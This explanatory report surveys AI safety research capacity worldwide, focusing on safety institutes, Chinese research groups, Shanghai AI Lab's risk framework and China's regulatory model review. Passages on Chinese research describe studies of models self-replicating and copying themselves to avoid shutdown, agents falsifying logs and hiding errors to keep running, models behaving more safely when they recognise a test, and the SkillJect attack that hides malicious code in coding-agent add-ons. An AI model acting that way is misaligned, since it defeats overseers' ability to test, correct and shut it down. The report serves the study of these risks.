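# AI safety research outside US and UK laboratories, and what it means for models used worldwide

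## What is safety research capacity, and why does its location matter?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Companies that build the systems do some of this research, as do universities and non-profit groups. Since 2023, government bodies that test the most capable systems have done a growing share. Most of the best-known work comes from a few organisations in the United States and Britain, but people use the systems nearly everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments requested at a 2023 summit, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, though across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate is probably below 10%.

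A country whose people use an AI system built abroad can either rely on others' assurances that it is safe or check for itself. Checking requires safety research capacity, meaning the people, money, computing power, access to models and legal authority needed to study AI systems and test them for danger.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given date. Alignment means making such a model pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. For example, if a programmer asks a model to repair some code until it passes a set of tests, a misaligned model might leave the code broken and rewrite the tests so that it passes.

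An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. The British government's AI Security Institute, for instance, gives models cybersecurity tasks at the level of an apprentice. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the average success rate at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Evaluations can miss a dangerous ability before release because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

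A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers can train safeguards into the model or add them around it, such as a filter that checks each question and blocks requests for help growing a pathogen. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

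Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models of this kind. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Britain's was the first, and is now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

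### Five parts, and what happens when one is missing

Skilled people come first because evaluations have to be built. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent thousands of staff hours building the test sets it used in its first year. Money pays for those people and for outside research. Computing power is easier to overlook, but a model with a larger computing budget can make more attempts at a problem and work on it for longer, so a test with a small budget may make a dangerous model look harmless. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI gave this warning about cyber risks in July 2026 and added that the most informative evaluations may be expensive.

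Access to models varies. Anyone can test a public model through the same interface as its customers. Pre-deployment access, which means examining a model before its public release, depends on the developer. Legal authority is the power to demand that access or to act on test results.

The UK AISI is a sensible yardstick for institutes elsewhere, since it had the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). As of June 2026 the AI Security Institute listed:

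- more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading companies and universities;
- £66 million in funding per financial year, and more than £15 million in research grants;
- priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion;
- pre-deployment access to leading models, along with close working relations with the companies that make them.

The institute has four of the five parts and lacks only legal authority. It cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

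The goodwill lapsed temporarily in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British testers until American authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources, as summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying that the companies are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. It was the second time in a month that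 Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute.

The Trump administration then reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the gap at 17 days.

The UK AISI had the same staff, budget and computers during those days as before. It could still test the new models as an ordinary customer once they were on sale, but it lost the chance to test them before release, when a tester's findings can still change the product. Two weeks later, the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This was nearly two years' funding at the June rate, although in September the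 institute had lacked early access rather than money.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain needs a law on access to AI models. *Guardrails for growth*, its report published on 18 November 2026, lists "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. But the committee also observed that firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. A statute could perhaps make early testing a condition of selling in Britain, but it could not settle what a company should do when the British government requires something that the US government has asked it not to do. Legal authority is therefore most useful to governments that have the developers on their own soil, which is one reason why location matters.

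### From Bletchley to the Network

The first institute grew out of a British task force on AI models that had been working since April 2023. The government announced it around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November of that year. Its stated aim, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to keep both Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The OECD's database of AI policies, in its entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore as countries that used the British institute as a model.

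At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made safety commitments and governments released a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. On 21 November 2024, officials met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some took part through a government office with a mandate for AI safety rather than a dedicated institute, so membership alone is weak evidence of capacity. The members planned to work on research, common testing practice (including joint tests), shared guidance on interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

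China and India were not among the ten, and the list was the same in early 2026. Their absence is odd because Chinese companies build many of the leading open-weight models, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where the Network's members planned to meet. Both countries do take part in some international work on AI safety. They nominated experts to the advisory panel of Bengio and colleagues, as did Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but that panel reviews evidence and does not test models.

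In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members confirmed the change in San Diego, and the UK became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. The trade publication MLex emphasised the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

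The British institute had dropped the same word ten months earlier. Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The American member is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, "the US centre"). The names are limited evidence of a change in research, since the UK AISI still lists alignment and the control of misaligned systems among its research areas. The Network's new focus does look narrower than the founding plan, though. Testing was one of four strands in 2024 but made up nearly all of the public agenda by the end of 2025.

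### How to count capacity

Papers are the easiest thing to count across countries. The best recent worldwide figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington. ETO's *AI safety* covers articles from 2019 to 2024 and counts an article towards a country if at least one author works at an organisation there. The table's last column covers only the most-cited tenth of articles, roughly.

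| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth over the period | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 4% |
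| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | outside top ten |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 2% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | outside top ten |
| Singapore | outside top ten | – | – | 3% |
| South Korea | outside top ten | – | – | 2% |

On these numbers, the United States leads but does not dominate, and Singapore has far more influence than its size would suggest. But these findings depend heavily on the definition of "safety". ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* uses a deliberately broad one, covering research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world. This includes work on alignment, monitoring, explainability, biased data, resistance to noisy or hostile inputs, and user training, but excludes most work on privacy and much work on public policy. Analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team wrote keyword rules,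 kept those that were right at least 74% of the time, and used them to train a classifier that sorted the remaining articles.

Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, is among the top ten companies in the rankings, with 93 articles, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The table therefore measures a broad academic field, of which work on frontier models is only a part. A country could rank high in it without having anyone who has tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

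The data also have gaps. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the counts omit non-public research and research published only in Chinese, that some articles lack information about where their authors work, and that the classifier produces false positives. Comparisons between editions are also unreliable. That earlier release attributes 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 to the United States, or about 13,500. The newer one attributes 11,829, or 21%, to it for 2019 to 2024. Because American output grew over the period, replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count. The database or the classifier must have changed, so the drop from 30% to 21% is not evidence of an American decline. Despite these problems, the finding that safety is a small part of AI research, about 2% in the earlier release, probably holds.

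Staff numbers are a better measure of what a testing body can do, but institutes differ in whom they count. The UK AISI's "100+" includes technical staff but not its policy and operations teams. Budgets also differ in what they include. The UK AISI lists its £66 million separately from its computing facilities, so an institute that pays for computing out of its own budget may look better funded than it is.

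Counting the models tested gives the same weight to a quick automated run on a public model as to weeks of expert work on an unreleased one, although it seems the most direct measure. The UK AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). None of the four measures would have shown anything unusual in late September 2026, when the best-equipped institute in the world could not examine the newest American models before their release.

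### A few strong centres, or many

There are broadly two views of how much safety research capacity the world needs, and where. The first is that a few strong centres are enough, because anyone can use their public findings. Testing is expensive and few people do it well, so twenty under-resourced institutes repeating the same tests would waste money and expertise. Centres can also share their tools. The UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes already use it. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in London can also do so in Nairobi, so both cities should be able to rely on one good test.

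On the second view, each country needs its own ability to check the systems it uses. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agree safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, and that evaluations should therefore consider different languages and cultures. For example, a test in English may miss a safeguard that fails in Swahili. The events of September also support this view, since a country that relies on the British testers depends on whoever can cut them off.

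The first view also depends on more openness than exists. Publishing the details of a dangerous ability can help people reproduce it, and the Network's members list what evaluators should share as an open question. The AI Security Institute describes part of its work as "sharing findings with allies", so other governments get only what it chooses to publish. The problem with the second view is cost. Few countries can pay for anything like the British institute, and a government with a weak one might trust a test that missed problems a better-funded tester would have found.

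Much of the disagreement is empirical. If results from one language and one laboratory hold elsewhere, and the centres keep their access and continue to publish, most countries would need only a small team that can interpret other people's results. If results don't carry over, a country without its own testers won't know which of its risks the published tests have missed.

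## Who does AI safety research in China, and what has it found?

China is the hardest case for the view that a few strong centres are enough, because it is a major source of open-weight models but has no public body with anything like the UK AISI's testing team. It does have a fast-growing safety research community, mostly at universities and one large state-backed laboratory. Some of its findings matter well beyond China because they concern whether a safety test is still informative once the model recognises it as a test.

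### The main groups

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, keeps the most detailed public record of AI safety research in China. Its July 2026 report listed 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had listed 11.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most prolific, having co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers Concordia counted. It has published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and has twice tested other developers' models against it. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, according to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China (2026). At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise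 each other's evaluation results.

Tsinghua University in Beijing has the best political connections. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour), leads its College of AI, which opened an AI safety hub in July 2026. The host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution attended the launch and found no English-language coverage of it. According to the show notes for the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China*, speakers want the hub to become a shared research centre like Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. They plan to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing, and a European professor on the founding board is moving there. The hub's budget and staff numbers are not public.

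Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the two best-known Chinese experiments on dangerous model behaviour, described below. Researchers at Peking University led a widely used survey of alignment methods in 2023, and more recently studied how to reactivate safety mechanisms that further training has hidden. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works for the city government under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the institute appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models.

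Company teams are harder to study from outside. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a department for alignment and "preparedness" in its AI laboratory, Seed. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese news report that no other frontier laboratory in the country has such a department. The department will write specifications for model behaviour, run evaluations, do alignment training and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its first members will come from Seed's Responsible AI and Chat teams, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), so at first ByteDance may be reorganising its safety staff more than adding to them.

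Chinese AI companies publish few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. The share is higher when counted by company instead of by model, and Cognitive Revolution reports that five in ten companies publish some safety evaluation.

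Concordia also takes part in the field it reports on. It wrote the risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab and belongs to the standards group that Zhou chairs. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to brief OpenAI's staff in San Francisco, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). The best source on Chinese safety research is therefore a partner of the field's most productive laboratory in China, which matters when Concordia's count is the only one available.

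### Why universities do the work of non-profits

In the United States, much AI safety research began in small non-profit groups such as METR and Redwood Research. According to Cognitive Revolution, such groups usually start with a few people who have an unpopular idea and persuade one wealthy patron to fund them for years. China has almost no groups like these, and academics there do the equivalent work.

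The law is part of the reason. A foreign non-profit that wants to operate or pay for activities in China must either register an office there or run a temporary project through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the money. An American foundation therefore cannot simply send a grant to a few independent researchers in Beijing. Chinese charities are constrained too, by a 2023 amendment to the Charity Law which states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that such rules favour established institutions, and that independent safety researchers have "basically no money".

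No one has published figures that would test this claim. In 2023, Chinese charities and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but the statistics do not separate AI safety from other science. One per cent of the science money would be 146 million yuan, about as much as the UK AISI has given in research grants, so a lack of private wealth is unlikely to be the obstacle. State and university budgets presumably pay for most of the existing work, though the amounts are unknown.

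University posts give professors students and steady salaries, and in China they also provide a route to officials, because the government often relies on academics for policy ideas. But Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, and Singer and colleagues observe that research priorities stay in line with national objectives. Researchers still publish unflattering results about Chinese models, as the Fudan experiments show, but this alignment with national objectives may explain why few people work on some subjects. When the podcast's host asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety about *AI 2027*, an American scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI, the professor called it "too political".

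### How much they publish, and on what

Concordia counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, about 36 in June 2025, and 57 in April 2026. By November 2025, its database held more than 700 papers, going back to April 2023.

Concordia counts only papers that are technical, have Chinese authors and concern the safety of frontier models. The last condition excludes the most papers and is the most open to judgement. The country table in the previous section uses a much broader definition, under which China produces about 94 safety articles a month, more than Concordia finds even now. Most of those articles presumably concern the reliability of ordinary AI systems, which Concordia leaves out.

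The trend in Concordia's counts is more reliable than the counts themselves, because Concordia has followed the same field throughout. But the two recent figures each cover a single month, and conference deadlines can raise or lower a month's count. AI research as a whole has also grown, and the counts don't show whether safety's share of it has increased. Comparisons with other countries are even rougher. The podcast's host guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred AI safety papers a month.

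Research is currently strongest on the safety of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a "flood" of papers on the topic that spring. Some present defences. Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG monitors an agent, reports failures and diagnoses their source. Tianjin University's AIR detects an incident, guides the agent through containment and recovery, and then writes a rule to prevent another. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage.

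Other researchers look for weaknesses. For example, the SkillJect attack hides malicious code in the add-on packages that coding agents use, and triggers it with innocent-looking instructions in the documentation. A filter that reads only the instructions will miss it. The attack worked 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for simply inserting the malicious instruction.

Chinese groups also publish many papers on keeping a model's safeguards intact when someone trains it further, which matters because China releases so many open-weight models. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is growing too.

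Little research in China deals with a model's character. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written account of the values it wants them to hold. The podcast's host asked repeatedly whether anyone in China was trying something similar with Confucian ethics, and found that nobody was. One professor explained that the researchers are all engineers and that their generation knows little traditional philosophy. The host's impression is that Chinese researchers prefer clear rules and reliable compliance. He or she formed it from conversations during a two-week visit, but it fits the published work, most of which treats safety as an engineering problem.

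### A safety institute without testers

In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its representatives introduced it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people for the most thorough study of CnAISDA, and concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test models itself.

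CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies. Its members include:

- Tsinghua University, which supplies its address and telephone number;
- Shanghai AI Lab;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre;
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, also under the industry ministry, which has little background in AI safety and may be there to speak for industrial development.

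The association's leading figures include Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced its launch in a newspaper article but does not appear on its website.

After Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups tried to become the national equivalent. New institutions appeared in both Beijing and Shanghai, and more than one website was presented as that of China's institute. Forming a coalition was partly a way for the government to avoid choosing between them. It also let China take part in discussions among safety institutes without placing new requirements on Chinese developers at a time when the leadership wanted AI to drive economic growth.

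Measured against the five parts of capacity, CnAISDA has skilled people only through its members and has no known legal power to demand a model. Three of those members (Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy and the China Academy) run evaluations, although Singer and colleagues found their quality and nature sometimes unclear. The association's one domestic task since then began in July 2025, when it became the umbrella body for a set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. DeepSeek did not join that round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. A foreign government that wants to know what a Chinese model can do would learn more from Shanghai AI Lab than from CnAISDA.

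### The 45-degree line and the three zones

Shanghai AI Lab's approach starts from a principle that Zhou set out in a 2024 speech. Zhou argued that each gain in a model's capability should come with an equal gain in safety. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, this would be a 45-degree line. A model below the line has become capable faster than it has become safe. According to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese models are visibly below it, and people in the Chinese field don't much dispute this.

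The line is useful as an illustration but works poorly as a measure, because capability and safety have no common unit. Whether a model is above or below the line depends on how someone scales the two axes. The line also doesn't show when a developer should stop. The laboratory and Concordia wrote a separate framework for that, which Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies to real models.

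The framework begins with three questions about each risk: where people will use the model (the deployment environment), who or what could cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model would have to be able to do (the enabling capability). For a biological attack, the environment might be a public chatbot, the threat source might be a malicious novice, and the enabling capability might be the ability to give good advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. If any of the three is missing, the harm does not happen that way.

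The answers lead to two kinds of limit. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as an attack with mass casualties. A yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario through which a model could contribute to that outcome. The two lines divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen the protections and control who uses the model and how.
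- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough.

The yellow zone's "controlled deployment" is hard to apply to open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user, but a developer can't control how a model is used once its weights are public. Because the framework's analysis includes the deployment environment, it could in principle put the same model in a higher zone when its weights are open. In practice, Chinese regulation applies to the service a company offers rather than to the underlying model.

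### What the risk analyses found

For the 2025 analysis, the laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July of that year. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight. The testers used a Chinese evaluation platform and Inspect, the UK AISI's free software, so testing methods had already spread even where institutions had no ties.

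| Risk area | What the tests measured | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Troubleshooting laboratory procedures; dangerous knowledge and willingness to share it | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
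| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to serve the developer's | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

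(Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

No model reached the red zone. The biological and chemical result deserves the most attention, because the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line and wanted more detailed study before claiming anything further. The result for AI research concerns hidden goals, so it does not mean that the models were bad at AI research. In the analysis, newer models also scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, contrary to the 45-degree principle.

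An updated version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covers 13 newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It no longer covers collusion or biological and chemical risks. The second omission is more surprising, because the first analysis had left its largest open question in that area.

The cyber tests became more realistic. They have four levels: a single vulnerable machine, a vulnerable machine hidden among harmless ones, a chain of attacks in which each step depends on the last, and a target with active defences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1. It scored 0.59 on single machines but 0.37 when it first had to find the vulnerable one. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190 overall, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 0.161. No model completed a full chain of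 attacks. The published summary is inconsistent about defended targets. According to its text, every model failed, but its table lists a score of 0.333 for three models.

These results describe models from around the end of 2025 and are weak evidence about models a year later. In August 2026, Concordia's separate risk monitor reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

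In the persuasion tests, models shifted opinions in the intended direction in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations, and succeeded in 65% to 94% of attempts to manipulate a vote among other AI agents. These figures look more alarming, but any shift above zero counted as a success, so a model that moved nearly everyone only slightly would score close to 100%. We can't tell from them whether AI could change how people vote or what they believe a month later.

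### Can a model copy itself?

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. OpenAI and Google had rated the risk of self-replication at the lowest level for their leading models. The Fudan researchers set out to show that weaker models, which anyone could download, could already replicate themselves.

Researchers in China connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told each to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. When something got in the way, the systems sometimes shut down other programs or restarted the machine. In other scenarios, they copied themselves to avoid being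 switched off, or made copies that could also copy themselves.

Ten trials are enough to show that the models could do it, but too few to show how reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen, so the experiment does not establish that Qwen was better.

The more serious criticism is of the term "red line". The researchers gave each model its own parameters, a suitable computer and an instruction to copy itself, and nobody tried to prevent it. Under those conditions, self-replication mostly means copying files and starting a program, which system administrators do every day. A model that escaped outside such a test would also need to find and pay for computers, and to keep running despite people's attempts to remove it. A proprietary model would first have to steal its own parameters. An open-weight model would not, because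 its parameters are already on the internet, and this is the best argument for taking the Fudan result seriously.

Seven months later, Shanghai AI Lab tested a newer set of models and reported that none had crossed a red line. The two findings are compatible because the Fudan team treated the ability to replicate as the red line, while Shanghai AI Lab reserved red for an unacceptable outcome and required a complete copy on other machines. Two groups in the same city can therefore report opposite conclusions about similar behaviour, which is a problem for anyone hoping to write red lines into an international agreement.

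Later work has tested whether models would copy themselves unprompted. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab researchers gave agents realistic jobs running computer services, with pressures such as heavy demand or the threat of termination. More than half of the 21 models tested exceeded the researchers' own risk threshold. AI Safety in China reports that in a 2026 paper from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, some agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep running when they believed they might be shut down. In the paper's dilemmas, where only a harmful act would complete the task, eight of ten frontier models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. These scenarios were built to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. But the results weaken the argument that a model would copy itself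 only if asked.

### Do models behave better when they notice a test?

The second Fudan study, *Evaluation Faking* (2025, revised in 2026), began when researchers running routine safety tests noticed by chance that a reasoning model occasionally wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and then behaved more safely. They ran a range of models through standard safety benchmarks, searched the reasoning for signs that the models recognized the test, and compared the results.

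More capable models recognised tests more often. Reasoning models did so 16% more often than other models. Increasing model size from 32 billion to 671 billion parameters raised the rate of faking by more than 30% in some cases, while the smaller models rarely faked. Giving a system a simple memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and raised its safety score by 19%.

These comparisons cannot prove that the models are "faking". The most obviously dangerous questions are both the easiest to recognise as a test and the easiest to refuse, so the obvious danger might lead a model to mention the test and to refuse, without the recognition causing the refusal. The memory experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed something and the score moved, though remembering earlier dangerous questions could also make a model more cautious even if it didn't suspect a test. Reading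 a model's reasoning also misses any model that recognises a test without writing that it has.

The basic finding fits the warning from Bengio and colleagues about models recognizing tests, and later work has made it more credible. A Fudan group has built AutoControl Arena, which generates test environments automatically. It runs files, databases and tool responses as real code to keep them consistent, and uses a language model only for dialogue and other flexible parts. In these environments, weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to present misaligned actions as legitimate.

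If that pattern holds, good results from the most capable models deserve the least trust. In the Shanghai analyses, a model can land in the green zone for deception either because it is honest or because it detected that it was being tested. The same problem applies to tests in London and Washington. More realistic test environments help only while models can't distinguish them from real use, and each new generation is likely to be better at doing so.

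## How are Chinese models tested before release?

The Fudan and Shanghai experiments are research, so a Chinese company can launch a model without passing them. To offer a chatbot to the public in China, however, it must pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator. This review is compulsory, unlike testing by the UK AISI. It mostly checks whether the model's answers contain forbidden content, and barely covers whether the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen.

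### From training data to the public register

The legal basis for the review is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. If a public service could sway opinion or mobilise people, the company behind it must assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, that includes any general-purpose chatbot.

A national standard, GB/T 45654, sets out what the assessment should contain. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that ignored it would risk failing a review it can't avoid.

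For a company that follows the standard, the route to launch looks roughly like this:

1. Before collecting training data from a source, the company checks a sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it cannot use that source. It also filters everything it does collect.
2. Staff label examples to teach the model which answers are safe. A second person has to approve each safety label.
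3. During training, the company uses the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. It also inspects the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.
4. The company writes banks of test questions, puts samples of them to the model and scores the answers.
5. It applies to the CAC's office in its province, handing over its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service, then passes the application to the national administration for a further review. Successful services go on a public register.

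A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model completes a simpler registration with the provincial office. The public register listed 3,739 generative AI tools in mid-2025, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Most of them were probably apps of this kind. The register shows which services passed, but not how well they did.

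After launch, the company should refresh its test questions every month, update its keywords every week and repeat its assessment after an important update. Article 14 of the Interim Measures also requires a provider that finds illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly, fix the problem and tell the authorities, as the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes.

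### What the test questions are about

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types of risk | Minimum questions per type | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, gender, age, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright, trade secrets |
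| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Wrong or useless medical or financial information |

The main bank must hold at least 2,000 questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them for people to score and at least 1,000 for software to score, and 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two smaller banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the bank it should refuse and no more than 5% of those in the bank it should answer. The bank it should answer must include questions about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything that sounds political.

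Only three of the 31 types are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, separatism, and damage to national security or the national image. Regulators in many countries would recognise most of the others. But the political types belong to the group with the strictest requirements, which include at least 200 blocked keywords for each type, compared with 100 for each type of discrimination and no minimum for the rest. CSET also found that a 2024 forerunner of the standard included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

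Chinese rules affect the answers users get. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC) asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened on 4 June 1989. According to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), the model avoided both questions and suggested changing the subject, but it gave a detailed evaluation of Donald Trump. Such refusals also have other causes. In a study described in the same report, ten leading models, some from outside China, refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones.

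None of the 31 types covers biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control by name. Instructions for growing a pathogen might count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but giving them would barely affect a model's score. A model could give harmful answers to all 20 questions of one type in a bank of 2,000 and still score 99%. A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for defamation, but even one useful answer about growing a pathogen could be too dangerous to allow.

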